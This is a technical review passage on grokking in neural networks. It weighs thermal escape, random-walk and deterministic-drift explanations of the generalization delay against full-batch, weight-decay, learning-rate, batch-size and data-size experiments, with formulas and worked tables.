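On this account, the norm matters because it affects how lazy the network is. Large starting weights make a network lazy, and so does a large output scale. If this is right, changing the output scale should affect the delay in the same way as changing the initial norm. Kumar and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, in a network that other researchers had made grok by enlarging its starting weights. When they kept those starting weights but reduced the output scale, the delay shrank until it vanished. In two-layer networks whose starting weights had scale $\sigma$, the product $\sigma^2A$ controlled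 both the final test loss and how far the weights moved relative to their starting size.

This is strong evidence about how the initial norm affects the delay, but it does not show what the falling norm does later in a run with weight decay, when the features are also changing. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear. An experiment could test whether the norm acts only through laziness by holding the norm fixed when weight decay would normally reduce it, and adjusting the output scale to imitate the reduction. If it does, the delay should stay about the same.

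## Whether grokking needs noise

Thermal escape and slow drift predict different delays before grokking when a network trains without noise. Under thermal escape, the network needs noise to cross a barrier, so the expected delay grows without limit as the noise disappears, whereas under slow drift the delay stays finite.

Full-batch training has a temperature of zero, so Kramers' law gives an infinite wait. Ersoy and Wiesner's version, in which the logarithm of the wait is proportional to $B/\eta$, gives a finite wait here, but only because it leaves out the $1/n$ correction for batches that never repeat an example. So if a full-batch run groks, escape by minibatch noise can't be the cause in that run. Failure to grok is weaker evidence for such escape, because the run may have stopped too soon.

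### Plain gradient descent on modular addition

Gromov's main run trained a network on 49% of the addition table, using squared error and gradient descent without momentum or weight decay. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the test loss rose to a peak just before the network began to generalize. The weight norms started growing at about the same time.

To follow the growth of the wave-like weights that solve the task, Gromov used a measure from physics called the inverse participation ratio. If $\tilde w_\nu$ is the strength of a neuron's weights at frequency $\nu$, scaled so that the squares add up to 1, the ratio is

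$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_\nu |\tilde w_\nu|^4 .$$

The ratio is 0.01 for weights spread evenly over 100 frequencies and 1 for weights at a single frequency. In a run with AdamW, the average ratio rose slowly from the start of training, then much faster from around when the network generalized. So useful structure was already growing during the plateau, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

Gromov argues that once the training loss has fallen far enough, the network can lower it further only by learning the right features, but this explanation gives no formula for the delay before grokking. Close to the minimum amount of data, the delay became so long that Gromov could not rule out eventual grokking under gradient descent with only about 20% of the table. Momentum and AdamW both shortened the delay.

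### A slow direction and an accuracy threshold

As in Musat's toy model, a long delay doesn't even require features to learn. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear "student" to match a linear "teacher" by full-batch gradient descent. The loss is a simple bowl with no barriers. Let $D$ be the difference between the student's and teacher's weights, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the training inputs. With one output and no weight decay,

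$$D_{k+1} = (I - 2\eta\Sigma)\,D_k, \qquad L_{\text{train}} = D^\top\Sigma D, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = |D|^2 .$$

Test inputs vary equally in all directions, but a small training set may vary very little in some of them. The student learns those directions slowly, and its errors there barely affect the training loss. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

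Take two directions in which the training inputs have variances of 1 and 0.01. Let the student start with an error of 1 in each weight, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.08$. After $k$ steps,

$$L_{\text{train}} = 0.98^{2k} + 0.01\times 0.9998^{2k}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = 0.98^{2k} + 0.9998^{2k}.$$

For Gaussian inputs, this gives:

| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
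|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 22% | 16% |
| 113 | 0.020 | 0.97 | 95% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.67 | 99.9% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 100% | 56% |
| 9,800 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 100% | 95% |

The delay is about 9,700 steps. Test accuracy rises gradually here because the test inputs differ in size in the slow direction. If they all had size 1 in that direction, their errors would pass the threshold at about step 6,300, and test accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% in a single step.

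*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) constructs a family of noiseless gradient flows (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) in which the delay tends to infinity while the time for accuracy to rise from zero to one tends to zero. So neither a long plateau nor a sharp jump is evidence of noise.

Levi and colleagues also derived the delay for large random datasets. Let $\rho$ be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When $\rho$ is below 1, the training inputs' variance in the slowest direction is $(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$. Late in training, the test loss is $1/(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$ times the training loss, and both fall at a rate of about $4\eta(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$ per step. The delay is the time the test loss needs to make up that factor:

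$$k_{\text{delay}} \approx \frac{1}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt\rho)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt\rho}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, this is about 41 steps for $\rho = 0.1$ and 56,000 for $\rho = 0.9$. If $\rho$ is above 1, the training inputs miss some directions, so the student never generalizes fully.

Levi and colleagues call grokking in this model "an artifact of the definition of accuracy", because nothing special happens to the student when its loss passes the threshold. That seems right for their model, but it does not fully explain grokking in Gromov's network, where the test loss first rose and the features changed. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task shows grokking with feature learning and without noise. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses another such case, in which nuisance weights quickly fit the training data and the useful feature then grows slowly along an S-shaped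 curve.

### Full-batch runs with adaptive optimizers

The original grokking paper contained evidence that minibatch noise is helpful but not essential. Power and colleagues trained transformers for up to 100,000 steps on the rule for combining permutations of five objects. When the training set included a large share of all possible pairs of permutations, full-batch Adam without added noise produced some generalization. Minibatch noise helped, as did Gaussian noise added to the weights or the updates. Weight decay helped far more, reducing the data needed by more than half compared with most other changes. The learning rate had to be within a roughly tenfold range.

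These trials measured accuracy within a fixed budget, so noise may only have sped up runs that would have generalized anyway.

In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) compared full-batch AdamW with SGD plus artificial thermal noise, which is Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Under AdamW, a network with two hidden layers learned addition modulo 41 after about 200,000 steps. SGD with the added noise reached 60–80% accuracy, higher than without it, but did not generalize fully within a million steps. They conclude that grokking needs the uneven noise of an adaptive optimizer. But their AdamW runs were full-batch and so had no minibatch noise for the optimizer to reshape. What they call gradient variance is AdamW's running average of the squared gradient, which is positive even when the gradient is exact. The comparison shows that AdamW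 suits this task better than SGD, but it provides little evidence about whether AdamW needs noise.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained a network like Gromov's with AdamW for 100 epochs, then switched to full-batch gradient descent. The network still reached 99% test accuracy, although the switch had removed any minibatch noise.

### Instability and slingshots

Full-batch training removes minibatch noise but not every disturbance. Gradient descent overshoots when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and in real networks the curvature often rises to about that level. The loss then goes up and down over short periods, a regime called the edge of stability. The overshoots are deterministic, but they could carry a network over a small barrier.

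Adaptive optimizers can produce much larger kicks. Without momentum, Adam changes each weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta\,g}{\sqrt v+\varepsilon},$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $v$ is the running average of its square and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When gradients are tiny, $\sqrt v$ is tiny too, so the steps can stay large. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, showed that a simplified version of this rule is certain to converge on a quadratic loss if the curvature is below $2\varepsilon/\eta$. With their settings, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, that limit is 0.00002, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent.

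"The Slingshot Mechanism" (Thilak et al., 2022) describes a two-layer transformer trained on modular division using Adam without weight decay. The model fitted the training data by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In the meantime, training went through repeated cycles called slingshots: the norm of the last layer grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the norm levelled off. The model's features hardly changed while the norm was growing, then changed quickly around the spike. Without regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. The paper reports no slingshots with SGD.

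Raising $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ eliminated the slingshots, and the network then failed to generalize in 500,000 steps. This doesn't prove that the slingshots were necessary, because a larger $\varepsilon$ also slows all late learning. For a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$, the change makes each step about 500 times smaller. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), clipping the gradients to shrink the spikes slowed generalization but didn't prevent it.

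### Rounding error

Rounding error can prevent grokking. Most classifiers convert their output scores $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct answer's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is that answer's probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about $10^{-7}$ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct score is about 16 higher than the others (about 36 in 64-bit arithmetic), the computer rounds $p$ to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this softmax collapse.

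Networks reach such gaps because they can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up their scores. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon pointed largely in the direction that scales up the scores, particularly in the output layer.

They trained networks full-batch on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. Collapse came later with a 64-bit softmax than with a 32-bit one. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. Setting the correct answers' gradients to zero stopped generalization in much the same way, which is strong evidence that the collapse itself stopped it in the other runs.

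Their fix, StableMax, replaces $e^x$ in the softmax with

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & x \ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x<0 . \end{cases}$$

If the correct score is 10 and a wrong one is −10, softmax adds $e^{-20} \approx 2\times10^{-9}$ to 1, and the sum rounds to 1. Under StableMax, the corresponding ratio is 1/121. With StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without regularization, and their weight norms rose substantially. StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding, so it tests the role of rounding less directly than higher precision does. Higher precision was not enough to produce grokking at 40%.

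Another of their methods removes the part of the gradient that is parallel to the weights:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta .$$

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. Much of the delay in these tasks therefore seems to come from the network scaling up answers it already has. A network trained without noise that fails to grok may have stopped learning for numerical reasons, so its failure does not necessarily show that it needed noise.

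*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces slingshots to the same rounding. When rounding removes the correct answers' gradients, the small gradients of the wrong answers remain, with nothing to cancel them. The average of the last layer's weights and the average of its inputs then amplify each other and grow exponentially. Eventually, the score gap for some examples falls below the threshold and their gradients suddenly return. Adam has been dividing by very small past gradients, so the next update is about 40 times larger than usual.

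Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the spikes. In full-batch training on division modulo 97, test accuracy jumped at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes help by moving the network to other regions of the loss landscape. A run without minibatch noise can therefore still undergo repeated perturbations, but these come from the optimizer and the arithmetic and have no obvious temperature.

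They also cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that plain gradient descent with cross-entropy and no weight decay would need about $10^{100}$ steps to grok. The delay predicted from drift can therefore be finite but far too long to observe in practice.

### What noiseless grokking rules out

In full-batch runs with Adam and cross-entropy, slingshots may have played the role of noise. Gromov's run is much harder to explain this way. It used squared error and plain gradient descent, so it had no softmax or adaptive steps, and its training loss fell steadily, with little sign of instability. Levi and colleagues used a learning rate about 20 times too small to cause instability in their linear model. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes another solvable model that groks without slingshots, regularization or rounding effects.

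These results show that noise is not a general requirement for grokking. They are less informative about deep networks, because Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalize in the squared-error settings where shallow networks grok without regularization.

Noise may still determine the delay in a network that could grok without it. Suppose a network would drift to the generalizing state in 1,000,000 steps without noise, but would get there in 10,000 on average with minibatch noise. A full-batch run would eventually grok, which would prove that noise is unnecessary, but the delay in minibatch training would depend almost entirely on noise.

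Noise could also lengthen the delay before grokking. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) attributes much of the delay in SGD to the inconsistent order of training examples, and reports that removing this inconsistency can eliminate the delay. It limits the claim to SGD because Gromov's full-batch runs also grokked.

Thermal escape could still explain some cases of grokking if, as Ersoy and Wiesner suggest, grokking covers several mechanisms. Their suggestion is plausible, particularly since *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found grokking in linear models and Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. But Nanda and colleagues' full-batch transformer, which is close to the standard example of grokking, grokked without noise. Attributing the delay in a minibatch version of that run to thermal escape would require evidence that noise shortens the delay in that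 network.

### A paired experiment

One could test whether grokking needs noise by training a network with minibatches until it has memorized its data, saving the weights and optimizer state, and then continuing from that point both with and without noise. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) used a similar design. It held the weight norm fixed at different values and measured the delay from the point where the runs split, using twelve random seeds.

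The branches should share the same training examples, learning rate, weight decay and loss function, and compute the loss in 64-bit arithmetic to avoid slingshots. The delay should be in steps, since a minibatch epoch contains more updates than a full-batch one. Adam needs extra care because $v$ includes the noise:

$$v \approx g^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

If the noise is ten times as large as the gradient, removing it makes Adam's steps about ten times larger. The full-batch branch might then generalize sooner just because it moves faster. Using plain SGD, or applying the minibatch branch's $v$ to both branches, would avoid this.

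If thermal escape causes the transition, the full-batch branch should stay on the plateau for many times the typical minibatch delay, and the delays of minibatch branches with different data orders should have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. If drift is the cause, all the branches should generalize at about the same step. If noise delays generalization, the full-batch branch should generalize first.

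Existing data on the spread favour drift, at least in standard grokking tasks. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten configurations with five initializations each. The standard deviation of the time to grok was typically 8% of the mean and never more than 18%, which leaves little room for a memoryless wait. (Dong's nearly memoryless waits came from networks that had not yet fitted their training data.)

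Another check would be to fork the run at several points along the plateau and compare the remaining delays. If the wait is memoryless, the expected remaining delay is the same from step 8,000 as from step 2,000, whereas a network drifting toward the transition would be 6,000 steps closer to it.

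## How the delay depends on weight decay, learning rate, noise and data

A full-batch run that groks shows only that the network could grok without noise. How the delay changes with the training settings is more informative, because the accounts predict different changes. The table gives their predictions for plain SGD when one setting changes at a time.

| Account | Lower learning rate | Larger batches | Stronger weight decay | Added noise | More training data |
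|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium transition | favours feature learning if the prior stays fixed | same as lower learning rate | works against feature learning | works against feature learning | favours feature learning |
| Thermal escape | exponentially longer | exponentially longer | longer in Ersoy and Wiesner's network | shorter | depends on the barrier |
| Nucleation | no set rule | no set rule | no set rule | can help in moderation | shorter if a larger share is relevant |
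| Random walk | steps proportional to 1/η² | steps proportional to B | no set rule | shorter | exponentially shorter |
| Deterministic drift | steps proportional to 1/η | no change | steps proportional to 1/λ | little change | shorter, and very long near a critical amount |

The equilibrium row describes which state is favoured, since that theory doesn't predict timing. The random-walk row comes from Kozyrev's version of relaxation, where the delay grows with the square of the memorization time. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to memorize, so it should quadruple the number of steps in the delay.

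The equilibrium and escape accounts disagree about whether noise helps, so even the direction of its effect is informative.

### Correcting for the speed of training

A smaller learning rate slows training whether or not there is a barrier. To separate this slowdown from the effect of cooling, we can also measure the delay as steps times learning rate.

Suppose the barrier is five times the temperature. Halving the learning rate halves the temperature, so the barrier becomes ten times the temperature and the wait grows by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$. Each step also moves the weights half as far, which increases the number of steps by a further factor of two.

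| Change | Thermal escape | Random walk | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the learning rate: steps | × 297 | × 4 | × 2 |
| Halve the learning rate: steps × learning rate | × 148 | × 2 | × 1 |
| Double the batch size: steps | × 148 | × 2 | × 1 |

The last two rows agree for every account because noise strength depends only on $\eta/B$. If the delay, measured in steps times learning rate, changes with the learning rate but not with batch size, something other than minibatch noise is responsible.

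Using the wrong learning-rate correction when changing the output scale can reverse a result. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by the square of the output scale, which is correct for squared error and SGD. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) applied this correction to a transformer and found that larger output scales slowed grokking. When the learning rate stayed fixed, smaller output scales slowed it instead. The usual AdamW software also multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so changing the learning rate changes the regularization at each step.

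### Weight decay and the weight norm

The best-known early measurements are in *Omnigrok* (2022), by Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark. In Truong and colleagues' summary of the paper, networks generalize in a region of moderate weight norm, and weight decay brings them there by shrinking the norm exponentially. The delay is therefore inversely proportional to weight decay but, as in the drift account, grows only with the logarithm of the initial norm. If the norm shrinks by 0.1% per step, a network that starts at twice the norm at which it generalizes reaches that norm in 693 steps, and one that starts at four times that norm reaches it in 1,386.

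Later sweeps give fairly consistent results for weight decay. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with AdamW, using ten seeds per setting. The last column below is calculated from the paper's normalized times.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean step at 99% test accuracy | Approximate delay |
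|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 990 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

As weight decay rises from 0.1 to 1, the delay falls about twelvefold, close to the tenfold drop that drift predicts. The total time falls only sixfold because it includes the time to memorize. An exponential law fits the delay badly. Under such a law, equal increases in weight decay would divide the delay by the same factor. But raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 divides the delay by 2.9, while raising it from 0.5 to 1, an increase two and a half times as large, divides it by only 2.2.

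The full-batch sweep in *Feature Lottery?* covered the same tenfold range and also favoured a power law. At the weakest weight decay, the measured time was about 1.7 times what the best exponential fit predicted. A tenfold range of weight decay is therefore wide enough to tell the two laws apart. The direction again counts against a barrier like the one in Ersoy and Wiesner's network.

The failures at the two ends of the table seem to have different causes. The runs at 0.01 were very unlikely to grok in time, because they stopped after 15,000 steps, with their squared norm still falling, and the trend from the other settings puts the delay at around 120,000. At 2 and above, the strong weight decay itself seems to have made generalization difficult. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found that both too little and too much weight decay prevent generalization. The equilibrium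 theory predicts an upper limit on weight decay, at least qualitatively, because strong weight decay heavily penalizes large, specialized weights. A formula proportional to $1/\lambda$ does not predict this limit.

Theory also gives a reason to expect the inverse law. In the model of *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), once the output layer has fitted the data, the signal that trains the hidden features is proportional to weight decay, so weight decay acts as the learning rate for features.

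### Predicting the delay from the norm

The same group turned the shrinking norm into a forecast. For AdamW, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, give

$$k_{\text{delay}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\,\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_*}.$$

$V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared weight norm when the network memorizes, and $V_*$ is its value when the network generalizes. Weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at the rate $2\eta\lambda$. The fitted constant $\kappa$ is about 0.25, so the norm actually shrinks at about a quarter of that rate. With $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, $V_{\text{mem}} = 11{,}900$ and $V_* = 2{,}501$, the predicted delay is about 3,100 steps.

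They fitted the two constants at one setting and used them to predict the delays in 26 runs at other learning rates and weight decays. The mean error was 17.7%, although the delays varied 41-fold. Repeated runs at a single setting differ by around 20%, so the predictions are good and strongly support the $1/(\eta\lambda)$ scaling.

The evidence that the norm itself triggers grokking is weaker. Under the formula, multiplying all the weights by 0.9 should shorten the delay by about 420 steps. In three paired runs, the median change was an increase of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from −353 to +419. The interval narrowly excludes the predicted change, though three pairs are very few. When the norm was frozen or weight decay was removed after memorization, none of the six runs grokked, while all three normal runs did.

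The frozen runs may just have needed more training. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues held a two-layer network's norm at a chosen multiple of the value at which it normally grokked. They trained the network full-batch on addition modulo 59, with 16 seeds per setting, and it grokked at every norm they tried for this modulus.

| Norm relative to its usual value at grokking | Median grokking time, in steps |
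|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

No run at 1.30 grokked before step 20,000, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that a high norm prevents grokking. Briefly changing the norm had little effect because training soon restored its usual value.

They describe this relationship as exponential, with a departure at the highest norm. However, the norms span too narrow a range to establish that. A power law with exponent about 7 fits these four medians slightly better than an exponential ($R^2$ 0.995 against 0.992) and accounts for much of the departure. Even a true exponential would not be evidence of thermal escape, because training was full-batch. The result fits the lazy-to-rich account better, since a larger norm tends to keep a network in the lazy regime.

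### Learning rate

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law* also includes a learning-rate sweep, with five seeds per setting and batches of 512 examples.

| Learning rate | Mean grokking time, in steps | Steps × learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1.68 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.76 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.64 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.14 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 (4 of 5 runs) | 10.04 |

Under pure drift the last column would be constant, but it rises sixfold. Truong and colleagues suggest that the ratio of the norms may change with the learning rate, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. If the shrinkage rate they measured at a learning rate of 0.001 scales with the learning rate, then by step 100,350 of the slowest runs, the squared norm's distance from its final value would have fallen by a factor of about a million. The norm had probably settled long before the network generalized.

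Thermal escape and the random walk both predict a longer delay at low learning rates. The observed increase does not show which law the delay follows, because an exponential in $1/\eta$ and a power law fit the last column about equally well, with $R^2$ of 0.90 and 0.94 respectively. A random walk would have raised the values in that column twentyfold.

The full-batch experiments show the opposite trend. With the norm held at its usual value, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.008 cut the grokking time from 4,077 steps to 1,256, so steps times learning rate rose from 4.1 to 10. Without the constraint, the grokking time varied sevenfold across a tenfold range of learning rates. In these runs, lower learning rates were more efficient when training time is measured as steps times learning rate.

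This contrast might mean that minibatch noise helped in the first sweep and that low learning rates removed too much of it. But it is only suggestive, because the two studies also used different networks and ranges of learning rate. *First-Passage Prediction* weakens it further. It used almost the same transformer and the same range of learning rates as the sweep in the table, which gives an exponent of about 1.7, but it obtained $1.02 \pm 0.08$, consistent with the value of 1 that drift predicts.

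### Batch size at a fixed learning rate

Changing the batch size alone is a cleaner test of noise. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, varied batch size, learning rate and regularization separately. They trained a two-layer network with Adam on addition modulo 127 and on combining permutations of five objects, with ten runs per setting. The main term of their theory is

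$$k_{\text{delay}} \approx \frac{s}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\rho_M}{\rho_G}, \qquad s \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt B},$$

where $\rho_M$ and $\rho_G$ are the weight norms at which the network first memorizes and first generalizes, and $s$ is the typical size of the number by which Adam divides each gradient.

Quadrupling the batch size should therefore halve the delay. Luo and colleagues report that the measured times follow the theory, with constants fitted to the data. Thermal escape instead predicts a longer delay. If the barrier is initially five times the temperature, quadrupling the batch size would make the delay 148 times as long, even if the temperature fell only as $1/\sqrt B$, as it does for a simplified version of Adam.

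Noise lengthens the delay in their theory without acting as heat. They add the weight-decay penalty to the loss, so Adam divides the penalty's gradient by $s$ too. Larger batches have less noise, which makes $s$ smaller, so the weights shrink faster. AdamW, which applies weight decay separately, would not have this effect, and neither would plain SGD. The result supports the drift account for networks trained with Adam, but Ersoy and Wiesner's prediction concerns SGD and still needs to be tested with the same sweep under SGD.

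Song and Ye found a similar dependence on batch size in one coefficient of their fitted laws for memorization and generalization times. The coefficient followed $3.98 + 319/\sqrt B$, where $B$ is the batch size, and fell from 17.6 with minibatches to 7.2 with full batches. They call it a descriptive slope and do not infer a cause from it.

In a toy experiment in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) also found that noise was harmful. They trained a small network on ordinary addition of pairs drawn from ten numbers, with 45 pairs for training and 10 for testing. Each number had a single adjustable coordinate, and a decoder network computed the answer from the sum of the pair's coordinates. At low decoder learning rates, the network grokked with small batches but generalized promptly with large ones. The paper compares learning the right arrangement to growing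 a crystal, which needs gradual cooling and not constant disturbance. The result fits the equilibrium account's view of noise, although the experiment is far simpler than the usual grokking tasks.

### Injected noise and AdamW's divisor

Artificial noise added to the weights or updates has helped more often than minibatch noise. It helped in Power and colleagues' trials, in one of Dong's tasks when the noise was moderate, and in Acharya and Dhakal's SGD runs up to a certain level of noise. These results give limited support to explanations based on thermal escape or a random walk. Acharya and Dhakal's protocol specifies moduli 23 and 67 for the noise comparison, but the long delay under AdamW appeared at modulus 41, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether noise would shorten that delay.

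They explain the delay at modulus 41 by what they call variance gating. AdamW divides each gradient by $\sqrt v + \varepsilon$, where $v$ is the running average of its square. It can settle in a region only if the curvature there is below

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\,(\sqrt v + \varepsilon).$$

With $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, this limit is 0.0002 when $v$ is zero but 20 when $\sqrt v = 0.001$. Acharya and Dhakal measured a curvature at the generalizing solution 721 times higher than the limit set by $\varepsilon$ alone. They propose that the delay of about 200,000 steps is the time $v$ takes to grow large enough for the network to reach that solution.

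The high curvature is interesting because it conflicts with the picture of generalizing states as wide valleys. The proposed explanation for the delay is less convincing. With the paper's settings, $v$ averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, so it cannot accumulate over 200,000 steps. It can rise late in training only if recent gradients have grown, and that growth could be a result of the transition rather than its cause. Gradients are also usually large at the start of training, so the limit should already be high then.

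In their sweep of $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-1}$, tasks of intermediate difficulty generalized fastest near $10^{-4}$, and harder ones did worse as $\varepsilon$ approached 0.1. As in Thilak and colleagues' slingshot experiment, a larger $\varepsilon$ shrinks the steps, so a network that simply drifts would also slow down, just as it would in a learning-rate sweep. The runs were full-batch, so they are no evidence for escape by minibatch noise.

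### Training data near the critical amount

More data shortens the delay in almost every experiment. In *Feature Lottery?*, raising the training share from 30% to 50% of the addition table reduced the grokking time from 8,900 steps to 1,250.

Changing the modulus has a similar effect, because a larger table contains more pairs. Acharya and Dhakal saw the delay disappear from modulus 67 upwards. They attribute this to memorization becoming too demanding, but the full table also grows from 1,681 pairs at modulus 41 to 4,489 at 67. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law*, the delay fell from 2,086 steps at modulus 53 to 585 at modulus 127. Memorization took 836 steps longer and generalization came 665 steps sooner. More than half of the fall therefore came from slower memorization, so a shorter delay doesn't always mean that a network generalizes much faster.

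The drift models predict that the delay grows particularly steeply near a critical amount of data. In Levi and colleagues' linear model, halving the distance from the critical point lengthens the delay more than fourfold. Montanari and Wang's single-neuron model also slows down near its threshold.

Kozyrev's random walk instead predicts an exponential dependence. The two measurements from *Feature Lottery?* are compatible with either. With 20% of the table, an exponential fitted to those two points predicts a grokking time of about 24,000 steps, and a power law in the training share predicts about 42,000. If the time grows as the inverse square of the distance from a critical share, the fit puts that share at about 18%, and grokking at 20% would take around 320,000 steps. Runs of up to a million steps at 20% and 25% would separate these predictions much better than more runs above 30%.

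## Whether minibatch noise behaves like heat

The equilibrium and thermal-escape accounts both put a temperature into formulas that physicists derived for heat. These formulas hold only if minibatch noise acts like a heat bath, such as the water that jostles a floating grain of pollen. The equal-ratio experiments found that the ratio of learning rate to batch size can control training, but it could do so even if the formulas didn't hold.

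### What a heat bath requires

Water kicks the grain equally hard in every direction and wherever the grain is. It also causes no lasting flow. Once the grain has settled into its equilibrium distribution, it moves from any region A to any region B as often as from B to A, a condition called detailed balance. A film of the grain would look the same run backwards. For Langevin dynamics with probability density $p$, the flow is

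$$J = -p\,\nabla L - T\,\nabla p ,$$

and with $p \propto e^{-L/T}$ the two terms cancel everywhere.

A steady state requires only that as much probability flows into each region as out of it. Ohzeki (2026), in *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics*, describes circulating flows that leave the distribution unchanged but alter how fast a system settles. Circulation can therefore make a formula for waiting times wrong even when the distribution $e^{-L/T}$ is correct.

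Two weights in a quadratic valley show when uneven noise causes circulation. If the curvatures are $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $D_{12}$ measures how strongly the noise in one weight is correlated with the noise in the other, the circulation is proportional to

$$D_{12}\,\frac{h_1-h_2}{h_1+h_2} .$$

If the two noises are independent, nothing circulates, however unequal they are. Each weight then simply has its own temperature.

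Noise that depends on the state can cause larger departures from equilibrium predictions. For example, two valleys of equal width and depth might be separated by a barrier of 0.01, with a temperature of 0.001 to the left of the peak and 0.002 to the right. If the temperature were uniform, the valleys would be equally likely under $e^{-L/T}$. But here the barrier is ten times the temperature on the left and five times on the right, and in the steady state the colder valley is about 210 times as likely as the warmer one.

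### Noise that disappears when the data are fitted

Suppose a model with one weight predicts $y = wx$ and trains on two examples, $x=1$ with answer 1 and $x=2$ with answer 2. With half the squared error as the loss, the two gradients are $w-1$ and $4(w-1)$, and their variance is

$$\sigma^2 = 2.25\,(w-1)^2 .$$

At $w=1$ the model fits both examples and both gradients are zero, so it makes no difference which example SGD draws. The temperature there is therefore zero at any learning rate and batch size. Weight decay or errors in the answers reintroduce some noise.

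| Set-up | Weight at the minimum | Noise variance there |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples fitted | 1 | 0 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.00004 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0.962 | 0.0033 |
| Fresh random error in each answer (standard deviation 0.1) | 1 | 0.025 |
| Second answer fixed at 3 instead of 2 | 1.4 | 0.16 |

The result in the last row depends on the model being too simple to fit both answers. A network large enough to memorize the data would also fit a fixed wrong answer, and the noise would vanish again.

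The variance that weight decay restores is roughly proportional to $\lambda^2$, because the data gradients that balance weight decay tend to shrink along with $\lambda$. If weight decay falls tenfold and the barrier to leaving the memorizing state stays the same, the temperature should fall about a hundredfold under SGD, or about tenfold under Adam, which divides by the typical size of the gradient. Even under Adam, a barrier that was five times the temperature would become fifty times the temperature, and the wait to escape would be more than $10^{19}$ times longer. In the weight-decay sweep by Truong, Truong and colleagues, which used AdamW, the delay grew only twelvefold. Thermal escape could fit that sweep only if the barrier shrank almost in proportion to the temperature.

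### Uneven noise and closed loops

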